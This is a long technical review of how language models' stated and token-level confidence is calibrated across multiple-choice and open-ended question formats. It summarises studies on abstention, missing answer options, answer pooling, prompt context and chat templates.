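Confidence was better calibrated than uncertainty for all three models on ComparisonQA, a set of factual questions. Uncertainty was better calibrated for two of the three on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions have even fewer possible answers. Uncertainty was also better calibrated in every case on the open-ended mathematics problems, but the difference in calibration error was at most 0.022, and every error was above 0.47.

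A badly overconfident model will look better calibrated under any prompt that makes it report lower confidence. Asking about uncertainty might do that without making the model's confidence any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. For Qwen on MATH-Perturb, the uncertainty prompt gave a lower ECE but also a lower AUROC, 0.525 against 0.571 with the other prompt. The DeepSeek model's AUROC was below 0.5 with both prompts, so it tended to report higher confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

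The benchmarks differ in their questions as well as their formats, so this isn't a paired test. Average confidence can differ from accuracy by at most the ECE, and this bound shows how much the difference in questions matters. On ComparisonQA, GPT-4o was right 92.0% of the time and had an ECE of 0.036 for stated confidence, so its average confidence was between 0.88 and 0.96. On MATH-Perturb, it was right 44.5% of the time and had an ECE of 0.526, so its average confidence was 0.97 if it was overconfident throughout. GPT-4o may therefore have been about as confident on both sets, even though its ECE was nearly fifteen times higher on MATH-Perturb, where it was less accurate.

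### Newer chatbots and the news

The most recent paired test measures accuracy but not confidence. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots with web search about same-day BBC News reports. Their main test used five-option questions in six languages. To check whether the format inflated the scores, they asked one day's questions in April 2026 both with and without the options, which gave 850 pairs of answers.

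With options, 86.9% of the answers were right. Without them, between 70.2% and 71.1% were right, depending on which of three language models graded them. All three graders agreed on 805 of the 850 answers, so the drop of 16 to 17 percentage points can't be due to one harsh grader.

The drop was smallest for Google's Gemini 3 Pro (11 points) and xAI's Grok 4 (13 points), and largest for GPT-4o mini (22 points), an older and smaller model. Gemini 3 Pro answered only 100 of the 150 questions the others answered, so its figure is less comparable. The six chatbots ranked in the same order under all three graders as they did on the multiple-choice test.

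This supports using multiple choice to rank models by accuracy, at least when the differences between them are fairly large, but not to rank them by calibration. Two models can stay in the same order on accuracy when the options are removed, while one lowers its stated confidence by the right amount and the other doesn't lower it at all.

Given the size of the drop, a chatbot that was perfectly calibrated at 87% with options and stated the same confidence without them would have an ECE of at least 0.16. For GPT-4o mini, the same reasoning gives at least 0.22. These figures are hypothetical because nobody asked these chatbots how confident they were.

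Relative to the room for improvement, the options helped the chatbots about as much as they had helped GPT-4o on SimpleQA. Assuming the chatbots still answered correctly every question they had got right without options, they also got about 55% of the others right with the options, compared with 20% from guessing. Suzgun and colleagues had designed the distractors to be hard to eliminate, using near-miss numbers and misattributed quotes. But a chatbot can also use the options to decide what to search for, which a model answering from memory can't do.

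In another test, chatbots answered multiple-choice questions drawn from news stories that appeared after their training data ended. With web search switched off, they still scored between 51% and 61%. Some questions asked about older facts that a story happened to mention, such as when a district of Ankara was created, and the models may have known those. Still, a model can clearly score well above 20% on multiple-choice questions without knowing the day's news.

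### What ConfidenceBench can and can't be compared with

Calibration figures for recent models are easier to find when the test has options. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them state the probability that their answer was right. There are 50 questions in each of four categories:

- Spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over.
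- Calculations in which one slip leads to a plausible wrong answer.
- Words at a given place in a well-known book.
- Facts that a model can't find out, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

The last column of the table gives, for comparison, the Brier score for stating average accuracy as the confidence in every answer.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | Brier at constant confidence |
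|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score, but Opus beat the baseline of giving every answer the same confidence by a wider margin, so its stated probabilities better separated right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than this baseline. The human volunteer beat it by the widest margin, but this was only one person, who had internet access and a minute per question.

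These results also show that calibration error depends on more than accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost equally accurate, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's calibration error was twice as high, so the two must have stated quite different confidences. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the upper limits on average confidence are nearly the same, 0.89 and 0.90. If both models were close to those limits, the 0.141 difference in their accuracy accounts for almost all of the 0.146 difference in their calibration error.

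The difference between these figures and open-ended ones can't be attributed to the format or to progress, because the questions, models and formats all differ. Opus has an ECE of 0.069 on ConfidenceBench, for example, while GPT-4o had 0.450 on SimpleQA without options. With options, GPT-4o's ECE on SimpleQA was 0.037, lower than that of every model in ConfidenceBench and of the human volunteer. GPT-4o's stated confidence happened to be close to its accuracy on that set, which doesn't show that the 2024 model is better calibrated in general than its successors.

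The options also give a model a number to state when it is guessing, which an open-ended version would not. For the kiosk in Madrid, the prompt defines 25 as guessing at random among four options, and many models gave that number. They were underconfident, because they guessed right considerably more often than one time in four.

Refusals create another difference between the formats. ffrench-Constant and colleagues replace each refusal with a random answer at 25% confidence, which keeps models from scoring better by skipping hard questions. But random answers at 25% are perfectly calibrated on average, so frequent refusals lower a model's ECE. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer 18.7% of the time. Across the benchmark, most such failures were on the book questions, often because a model declined to reproduce copyrighted text, a reason unrelated to its confidence. Open-ended questions have no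 equivalent rule because they have no list of options from which to draw a random answer.

Most of the published example questions would make sense without their options, since a model can name a color, a word or a number without a list to choose from. Asking each of these questions with and without options would give the paired measurement of stated confidence that the news study lacks. The extensions that ffrench-Constant and colleagues propose include more questions, open models and a comparison with token probabilities, but not a version without options.

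## Missing evidence and missing answers in both formats

*Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) tests its method only on multiple-choice questions, to isolate gaps in factual knowledge.

A list of options can remove other sources of uncertainty. "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" stops being ambiguous if the list includes Sterling Holloway but not Scarlett Johansson. Options would also clarify most of the triplets' underspecified questions. A list can also hide output variability. If the options for a desert animal are camel, penguin, walrus and trout, a model that knows twenty desert animals has only one to choose, unless the test deliberately lists two, as WordNetMCQ does.

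A multiple-choice list creates a problem when the right answer isn't on it. Suppose a model gives George Washington a probability of 0.90 of being the first US president, Barack Obama 0.09 and Michael Jackson 0.01. If the test writer deletes Washington and the model only rescales the rest, Obama's probability rises to 0.90. The question is clear and the model had already given the right answer a high probability, so the sensible response is to reject the list. Missing evidence, such as a lost recording, can affect both formats, but an answer can be missing from the options only in multiple choice.

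### Removing the question, the recording or the options

In audio question answering, the question, the recording and the options are separate inputs, so researchers can remove one at a time. *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs* (Grace and Wang, 2026) tests four open models on five benchmarks. For four of the benchmarks, it also removes the options and uses a small language model to grade the written answers.

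On the three benchmarks of ordinary questions (MMAU, MMSU and MMAR), average accuracy fell from 60% to 29% when the answer options were removed. The table compares the AUROC of two kinds of score in both formats, averaged over the four models. First-token entropy measures the spread of the probabilities for the first token, which is the option letter in multiple choice. Sampled entropy measures the spread of ten sampled answers, grouped by letter or by meaning.

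| Benchmark | First-token entropy, options | First-token entropy, no options | Sampled entropy, options | Sampled entropy, no options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 0.821 | 0.694 | 0.786 | 0.674 |
| MMSU | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.753 | 0.680 |
| MMAR | 0.700 | 0.654 | 0.679 | 0.706 |
| AQUA-Bench | 0.646 | 0.707 | 0.636 | 0.727 |

The first token alone did better than ten samples on every benchmark when the model was given options, but sampling did better on three of the four when it wasn't. This resembles the reversal that Vashurin and colleagues found between MMLU and TriviaQA, but here the questions are mostly the same, so the format must account for a good part of it. The first token of a written answer is often "The", and the uncertainty appears in later tokens. Using the most uncertain token anywhere in the answer raised the average AUROC from 0.68 to 0.69, close to the 0.70 for sampled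 entropy.

The two formats share most but not all of their questions, because some questions make no sense without answer options. Grace and Wang dropped these from the open-ended test, including nearly a quarter of MMSU, but their multiple-choice averages seem to include them.

They then kept the options and removed either the question or the recording. Without the question, average accuracy fell only from 57.7% to 54.2%, and the AUROC of the top token probability fell by 0.010. Grace and Wang suggest that the options often make the question unnecessary. If the options are "a dog barking" and "a car horn", a model can pick the sound it hears without being told what to listen for. This is an extreme case of answer options clarifying an unclear question.

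Without the recording, accuracy fell by 17.8 points and the AUROC by 0.108. Sampled entropy rose from about 0.54 to 0.67, compared with 0.59 when the question was missing. The models therefore became less certain without the recording, even though they could still guess from the options. The fall in AUROC is weaker evidence of a fault in the score, because no score can predict which guesses will happen to be right.

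Grace and Wang did not grade answers with both the recording and the options removed. Doing so would show whether models detect missing evidence more readily when they have no options to choose from.

### Corrupting the inputs step by step

Evidence can also be present but contradictory. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) starts with a video, a sound and a text about the same subject, such as a dog or a car, then replaces one, two or all three with material about something else. Each of the 255 questions requires the model to recognize the subject and recall a fact about it. The five options are the right answer, three answers that would be right for other subjects, and an option to abstain.

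In one example, the video and sound come from a car but the text is about bells. When asked about the country of origin, Gemini 2.5 follows the text and answers Italy, but the correct answer is Germany.

Human annotators decided whether each case still had an answer. They almost never abstained when one or two of the three inputs were wrong, but abstained about 98% of the time when all three were. The ten models abstained too often with one or two wrong inputs and too rarely with three. Gemini 2.0 abstained on 44% of the questions when two inputs were replaced. When all three were replaced, the models' abstention rates ranged from 15% to 81%.

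The models' confidence fell much less than their accuracy. When all three inputs were replaced, Gemini 2.5's average token probability fell from 99.7% to 96.9%, while its accuracy fell from 96.5% to 60.0%.

Al Nazi and colleagues also ran two versions of Qwen3-Omni without options. Two language models graded the answers and agreed on 96.6% of them.

| Inputs replaced | Right response | With options | Without options |
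|---|---|---|---|
| None | Answer | about 90% | about 66% |
| Two | Nearly always answer | about 66% | about 6% |
| All three | Nearly always abstain | 57–72% | 8–22% |

Options therefore raised accuracy by about 25 points when the inputs were intact and 60 points when two were replaced. The first figure fairly measures how much a list of options helps a model recall a fact. The second is harder to interpret because the list also helps determine which answer counts as right.

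Suppose the video shows a car, the sound is rain and the text is about a horse. The annotators looked for the listed option with the most support, so they would choose Germany if it matched the car and no option matched the rain or the horse. Without the list, each subject is supported by one input, and a careful person would ask which one the question was about. The grader would still count Germany as the correct answer. Removing the list therefore changes the task, and this change must account for some of the 60 points.

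Following the text can't explain every result, though. A model that did so would be right whenever only the text was intact, yet open-ended accuracy in that condition was below 5%. Al Nazi and colleagues don't report the prompt they used without options, so it is hard to tell why accuracy was so low.

### Is it easier to abstain in free text?

The two experiments seem to give conflicting results on abstention. In the audio study, accuracy on AQUA-Bench, which includes unanswerable questions, rose from 49.9% with options to 59.4% without. Grace and Wang suggest that models abstain more easily in their own words, without distracting option labels. But Al Nazi and colleagues conclude from the last row of the table above that writing a refusal is harder than picking one from a list.

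The rise on AQUA-Bench is weak evidence, because the questions changed along with the format. Kuan and Lee (2026), in *AQUA-Bench*, built three kinds of unanswerable item:

- The right answer is missing, as when the options for a barking dog are cat, bird, lion and frog.
- The options don't fit the question, as when a question about an instrument lists moods.
- The recording can't answer the question, as when someone asks what color the barking dog is.

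Each list in these examples also offers "None of the above" or a similar choice. Models did worst when the correct answer was missing. On animal sounds, Qwen2.5-Omni got 96.4% of the ordinary questions right. Of those, it handled 20.5% correctly when the answer was missing, 83.6% when the options didn't fit, and 86.5% when the question couldn't be answered from the recording.

Grace and Wang's open-ended test keeps only two of the four groups of questions, the ordinary ones and those that the recording can't answer. If all four groups were the same size, dropping the other two would raise Qwen2.5-Omni's average on animal sounds from about 72% to 91%, even if its responses stayed the same. The open-ended prompt also included a hint about abstaining on the unanswerable questions, and Kuan and Lee found that such hints helped every model they tested.

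The problems also differ in how a model can detect them. The wording alone shows that a bark won't reveal a dog's color. In the omni-modal benchmark, the question looks normal, and the model has to compare three inputs to find that they conflict. The list of options helps there too, because it usually leaves out the answers that the false inputs suggest.

So the results don't conflict. The omni-modal comparison is the better evidence on abstention because it uses the same items in both formats, but it covers only two closely related models. A fair test would give models the same permission to abstain in both formats, and no such test exists for either benchmark.

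### Answer pooling

Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, propose a way to make a multiple-choice test harder without writing anything new. They call it answer pooling:

1. Take several questions about the same passage, image, video or topic.
2. Merge all their options into one shuffled list.
3. Have the model match each question to an answer, using each option at most once.
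4. In a separate test, delete some of the right answers and allow the model to write "none".

For $N$ questions and a pool of $M$ options, the chance of guessing every match is

$$\frac{(M-N)!}{M!}.$$

For five questions with four options each, that is about one in 1.9 million, compared with one in 1,024 when the model answers them separately.

In an ordinary test, a model can reach the right answer by rejecting three wrong ones. In the pool, it also has to reject options that fit the neighboring questions. A model that recognizes the right answer should lose nothing, provided no other option in the pool is also correct. Eltahir and colleagues therefore call the accuracy lost to pooling the elimination credit:

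$$\text{elimination credit}=\text{accuracy}_{\text{separate}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{pooled}}.$$

On QuALITY, a set of questions about long articles, the credit ranged from 0.03 to 0.24. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest credit, with accuracy falling from 0.955 to 0.923, and gpt-oss-20b had the highest, with accuracy falling from 0.712 to 0.474. Weaker models generally lost more accuracy.

Eltahir and colleagues tested whether a long list and a matching task might confuse a model that knows the answers. They replaced every wrong option in the pool with a right answer from an unrelated group, keeping the list the same length. All eleven models did better than on the ordinary test, so the loss must come from plausible wrong answers rather than the length of the list.

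That doesn't prove that elimination explains the whole credit. A pool contains more tempting distractors, and a model can know a lot about a passage and still choose one. Some of those distractors are also correct. Screening models flagged a second right answer for 7.5% of the QuALITY questions, which is more than enough to explain a credit of 0.03 but not enough to explain the larger credits.

Pooling is still a form of multiple choice, since the right answer is normally on the list. It removes only part of the help that a list provides.

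### What a printed "none" option changes

Eltahir and colleagues then deleted two of the five right answers in each QuALITY group. They compared the pool with two ordinary versions of the same items, each showing three of the original options. The instructions in one version allowed the model to write "none", while the other version included "None of these answers is correct" in the list of options.

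A model gives a false answer if it picks an option when the correct one is missing, and it abstains needlessly if it declines to answer when the correct option is available. Here are both rates for five of the eleven models.

| Model | False answers: pool | False answers: instruction | False answers: printed "none" | Needless abstention: pool | Needless abstention: printed "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
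| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

Across all eleven models, false-answer rates ranged from 0.17 to 1.00 in the pool and from 0.10 to 0.56 with a printed "none". The middle column shows that for gpt-oss-120b, most of the improvement came from going back to a short list. For the two Qwen models, the short list helped little, and nearly all the improvement came from printing "none" as an option. Every version allowed these models to write "none", but they rarely did until it was on the list.

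The printed option increased needless abstention for ten of the eleven models. How much this matters depends on how often the right answer is missing. Suppose Qwen2.5 7B is given 1,000 questions, and 50 have no right answer on the list. If the rates in the table hold, moving from the pool to a printed "none" would make the model correctly abstain on about 28 more of the 50, but also abstain on about 224 more of the other 950. The model would have answered some of those 224 wrongly anyway, so it would lose fewer than 224 right answers.

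An abstention option can also change how a model interprets the task. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added "Unknown" as an option to logic questions that asked whether a conclusion was true or false. Three recent models, including GPT-5.4-nano and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then chose it 34.5% of the time on average, though every question had an answer, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points. The same change had little effect on four-option exam questions, where abstention ranged from 0.2% to 7.4%.

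Replacing "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean" worked almost as well. One model's output described using the word "as a placeholder for uncertainty." Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option triggers abstention regardless of its wording, and that models imitate abstention without being unsure.

At least some of this has a simpler explanation. When the only options are "true" and "false", the model can infer that the premises either prove or disprove the conclusion, which it can't do once a third option is added. Both logic datasets originally included an "Unknown" label for conclusions that the premises leave open, so "Unknown" is a reasonable answer to consider.

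Declining was also partly justified. When the models had to choose between true and false on the questions they had declined, they got about 66% right. Allowing for lucky guesses, that suggests they could answer only about a third of those questions without guessing.

### When the model knew the answer

A model can give a false answer because it never knew the right one. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (Kim and Jung, 2026) reduces this problem by looking only at questions that a model answered correctly in all three attempts. Kim and Jung used 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, deleted the right answer, and told the model to abstain if no listed option was valid. GPT-5 still picked a wrong option for 10.2% of the questions it had reliably solved, Claude Sonnet 5 for 19.4%, and GPT-4.1-nano for 45.5%.

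The prompt also stated a scoring rule, with 4 points for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of $c$ points for a wrong answer. If the model thinks an option has a probability $p$ of being right, choosing it pays on average when

$$4p-c(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{c}{4+c}.$$

Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 2 raises this confidence threshold from 11% to 33%, so a model that accounted for the rule should abstain more often when its confidence is between the two. For the six models tested, the rate of wrong picks changed by at most 1.5 percentage points.

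The instructions mattered much more. When the prompt included the penalty but no warning that every option might be wrong, Gemini 3.0 Flash picked a wrong option on 31.2% of the questions it had reliably solved, compared with 9.1% with the warning. Part of that difference may be sensible behavior, because with a penalty of 1, a model that assumes the list contains a right answer should guess whenever it gives an option more than a 20% chance of being correct.

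Mathematics may be a favorable case, because a model can calculate the answer and check whether it is listed. On a mixed set of MMLU questions, GPT-5 mini picked a wrong option for 42.2% of the questions it had reliably answered before, compared with 12.8% in mathematics. Kim and Jung caution that the two sets also differ in other ways.

### Confidence after the answer disappears

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, measured how sure models were of their wrong picks, which none of these earlier tests of missing answers shows. They took 500 questions from MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions, and replaced the right answer with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". They then asked each model for its answer and how confident it was.

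| Model | Original accuracy | Original confidence | Abstention after removal | Confidence after removal | Wrong with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.828 | 0.809 | 0.192 | 0.691 | 0.186 |
| GPT-4o | 0.784 | 0.909 | 0.382 | 0.863 | 0.428 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.706 | 0.901 | 0.368 | 0.871 | 0.424 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.498 | 0.987 | 0.238 | 0.998 | 0.760 |

The last column is the share of all 500 questions that the model answered wrongly with a confidence of about 0.8 or more. The table omits a fifth model, Llama 3 8B, because its published figures include more confident wrong answers than wrong answers in total.

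GPT-5 rarely abstained, and did so less than the other three models, but it lowered its confidence most. About 23% of its wrong answers had high confidence, compared with 69% of GPT-4o's and nearly all of Mistral's. A system that withheld answers with confidence below 0.8 would withhold most of GPT-5's mistakes here. The average confidence after removal includes cases where a model correctly abstained, so it doesn't measure confidence in wrong answers alone.

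The wording of the abstention option probably lowered the abstention rates. Deleting the correct answer takes no information away from the medical question, so a model that can identify the right drug or diagnosis can reject the listed answers only by choosing a false statement, that the information is insufficient. "None of these answers is correct" would have been a fairer option. The wording could help explain why GPT-5 abstained about half as often as GPT-4o, even though it was the most accurate model on the original questions.

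A second experiment kept the answer options unchanged and added warnings that clinical details might be missing. Under the strongest warning, GPT-4o's confidence fell only from 0.909 to 0.895. The details weren't actually missing, and accuracy rose from 0.784 to 0.804, so a large drop in confidence wasn't justified, although Tahermazandarani and colleagues interpret the small one as a failure to respond to uncertainty.

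*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) describes a better way to test missing evidence in medicine. A language model removes critical details from each question, and the tested model answers the shortened version both with and without an option to abstain. This separates the effect of losing evidence from the effect of adding the option. Asking the same shortened questions without any answer options would show whether a model given a doctor's incomplete case requests the missing details or offers a confident diagnosis.

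## How confidence changes with the way it is read

A multiple-choice prompt usually ends by telling the model to reply with one letter, while the open-ended version may contain only the question. The two prompts then differ in both the list of options and the instruction to answer briefly, and the instruction alone can greatly change a confidence score.

### One answer in several contexts

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured this effect while holding the answer fixed. They asked five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters questions from TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and MMLU without answer options, for 20 pairings of model and question set. In a single reply, each model gave its best guess and the probability that the guess was right.

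A language model assigns a probability to any text, including text it would not have written. Kim and Kang could therefore insert the same guess after a different prompt and compute a new length-normalized token score, while keeping the guess's stated probability and grade unchanged.

| Text before the answer | Average token score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The question, then "Answer:" | 0.149 | 0.568 |
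| The same, with "Answer:" moved into the model's reply | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| The same, with an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| The original prompt, which also asks for a probability | 0.732 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 in every row, so it looks better than the token score in the first two rows and worse in the last two. Switching from the bare question to the original prompt changed which of the two signals was better in 8 of the 20 pairings by AUROC and in 8 by ECE, counting only changes too large to be sampling error.

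The token score's average ECE barely changed, from 0.309 to 0.308, because the score was too low in one context and too high in the other by similar amounts. It was too low in 18 of the 20 pairings when read after the bare question, and too high in all 20 when read in the original prompt. For a model that is right 44% of the time, average scores of 0.149 and 0.732 are equally far off. Which context looks better calibrated therefore depends on how hard the questions are, and adding options makes questions easier.

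The AUROC rose by 0.189. For comparison, when Grace and Wang removed the answer options from MMAU in their audio experiment, the AUROC of first-token entropy fell by 0.127.

Telling the model to give only a short guess had the largest effect. It raised AUROC by 0.173 or 0.109, depending on the order in which Kim and Kang made the changes. Asking for a probability had a much smaller effect, and in one order changed AUROC by only 0.002.

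Kim and Kang don't test why, but a likely reason is the uncertainty about format that He and colleagues described. After a bare question, a chat model may be about to write a full sentence. If this lowered every score by the same factor, AUROC would stay the same, but the effect is presumably stronger for some questions than others, which changes the order of the scores.

An answer also tends to score higher in the prompt that produced it, because the software chose each token for its high probability there. Kim and Kang collected a second set of answers with the short-guess instruction and scored both sets in the same contexts. The first set averaged 0.187 higher than the second in the original prompt, but the two averages were within 0.01 of each other after the bare question.

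Recalibration doesn't remove the problem. Kim and Kang fitted a conversion from token score to probability in one context and applied it in the other. The Brier score was 0.05 to 0.15 worse on average than with a conversion fitted in the context where it was applied. A developer who tunes a threshold on one prompt can't assume it will work on another.

The shift was at least as large in four bigger models, including one with 72 billion parameters. It was smaller in base models, where AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 pairings, though three of the five gave a usable reply less than 40% of the time. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) also found the chat version of Llama 2 more sensitive to paraphrased questions than its base version.

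These results may help explain why published comparisons disagree about whether stated confidence or token scores are better. Kim and Kang reviewed 15 comparisons from 12 studies, defining token scores broadly to include P(True) and agreement among samples. Of the 11 comparisons that stated the context for the token score, six used a prompt that didn't ask for confidence and five used one that did.

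### The same test with options

Kim and Kang repeated the experiment on SciQ and MMLU with four lettered options. The token score's AUROC now moved by only 0.043 on average, and the shifts never changed which signal had the higher AUROC. ECE moved by 0.057 or less for four of the five models, but for Qwen3.5-9B it moved by 0.343 on SciQ and 0.148 on MMLU.

Token scores therefore look much more stable with options, but the simpler of the two multiple-choice prompts already told the model to give only a letter. A fairer comparison is with the change from the open-ended prompt that asks for a short guess to the original open-ended prompt. AUROC changed by 0.050 between those two, close to the 0.043 with options, and ECE changed by 0.113, compared with 0.071 with options. The question sets differ slightly, but much of the apparent stability seems to come from the instruction to give only a letter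 rather than from the list of options.

Letter probabilities can also change a good deal with the prompt. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) measured an average ECE of 0.11 for them when the prompt asked only for a letter, and 0.28 when it also asked for a phrase such as "possibly" and showed five solved examples. Collecting both kinds of confidence in one reply saves computation, but it can make the letter probabilities less well calibrated.

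Another choice is whether to rescale the letter probabilities to sum to one. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) calculated ECE both ways for 125 combinations of model, test and prompt. The two values differed by 0.149 on average. For Mistral 7B on one version of a sentiment test, ECE was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with rescaled ones. Part of the average difference arose because their code used one rule to find the chosen letter and another to grade it. With a single rule, the average difference was 0.114.

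### Instruction tuning and the chat template

Most people use models trained to follow instructions, and they use them through a chat template, which marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the effects of instruction tuning and the chat template on MMLU. They read the letter probabilities of each base model, then of its instruction-tuned version without the template and with it. The table gives the ECE for each.

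| Model | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, tuning added 0.131 to the calibration error and the template added another 0.027. Accuracy rose at both steps for every model, so a loss of accuracy can't explain the larger errors. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) also reports that instruction tuning made open models overconfident on MMLU, regardless of the tuning dataset.

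Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and tuned models only on multiple-choice questions. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested open-ended questions, measuring calibration over groups of sampled answers with the same meaning. Base models were well calibrated at every size, even below a billion parameters. A model trained only to imitate example replies stayed better calibrated than one also trained with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse replies. Tuning can therefore harm calibration on open-ended questions too, and how much depends on the kind of tuning.

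### Confidence in the model's own answers

The chat template can also present the same answer as the model's or the user's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put an answer in one turn or the other, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. The table shows how much more confidence the models expressed when the answer was in their own turn. The first two columns are averages over the same six open models.

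| Method | MMLU with options | MMLU without options | GPT-5.2, MMLU with options |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.158 | 0.075 | 0.076 |
| Stated percentage | 0.181 | 0.165 | 0.112 |
| Stated phrase | 0.268 | 0.196 | 0.222 |

The effect therefore holds in the open-ended test but is smaller, especially for P(True). It also appeared on school mathematics problems and on TruthfulQA. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call it "ownership bias" and recommend showing the model its own answer as if the user had written it. On MMLU with options, this cut the average ECE of stated phrases from 0.50 to 0.24.

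The experiment doesn't quite isolate the effect of ownership. The prompts for stated confidence use "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other, so the wording changed along with the turn. In the multiple-choice test, the researchers also placed all four options in the model's turn, one after another, including options it would never have chosen. Three of every four answers were wrong by design, so anything that lowered confidence in every answer would improve ECE. They don't report AUROC, and their plots show little difference in confidence between right and wrong answers in either condition.

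Kim and Kang found a weaker preference for a model's own answers when they did not tell it who had written them. On questions that a model got wrong, its stated confidence was 0.044 higher in its own wrong answer than in another model's. This difference may reflect how plausible the model finds the answer rather than who wrote it.

The wording of the answer mattered more. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and models gave the standard form 0.152 more confidence than the first listed alternative where the two differed. On the same question set, they gave the standard form only 0.074 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer. When Kim and Kang used the alternative form, models gave the right answer slightly less confidence than the wrong one.

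Models write their own answers in open-ended tests, but in multiple-choice tests they choose from answers the test writer worded. Stated confidence could therefore differ between formats just because models rate familiar phrasing higher.

### Three ways of asking

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested whether different ways of asking a model for its confidence give the same ranking of its answers. The tests used five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on open-ended factual and mathematical questions. For the first request, the model gave a number from 0 to 100, and for the second, it chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea". For the third, it could answer or pass, scoring 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for passing.

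The minimum rank correlation that would count as agreement was set at 0.60 before the data were collected. All three pairs fell below this, with correlations of 0.126 between the number and the label, −0.069 between the number and the choice, and 0.247 between the label and the choice.

Nearly nine in ten of the stated confidence numbers were 90 or higher, which partly explains the weak rank correlation, since it is hard to rank values that are almost the same. But the models also contradicted their own stated confidence. Under the scoring rule, answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever confidence is above two-thirds, yet the models still passed 27% of the time when they had stated 90 or more.

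Larger models may rate themselves more consistently when the prompt changes. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) had models rate themselves on several scales, once with the standard prompt and once with a choice of ten phrases. The ratings related to competence agreed strongly between the two, especially for larger models such as Claude and GPT. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) located the components that inflate stated confidence in one small model, Qwen2.5-3B. Six to eight of the top ten remained the same when the request was reworded, so part of what inflates confidence persists across wordings, even if the stated number changes.

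*Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that asking models to rate their confidence from 0 to 20 gave more informative ratings than the usual scale of 0 to 100.

### Overstated and unreadable replies

Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five small instruction-tuned models for their confidence on the ten-option MMLU-Pro. The models were right 16% to 29% of the time, and their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy.

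| Model | Accuracy | ECE, letter probabilities | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.227 | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.275 | 0.125 | 0.707 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.294 | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.259 | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.157 | 0.497 | 0.783 |

The difference was in the same direction for every model when the models were asked for a percentage instead of a decimal. On four easier tests, however, the ECE of stated confidence was often close to that of letter probabilities, and sometimes lower. A model that stated about 90% confidence for every question would produce much the same pattern. So giving a model a list of options doesn't guarantee good calibration, even though GPT-4o's stated confidence was well calibrated when it had options in Chhikara's experiment.

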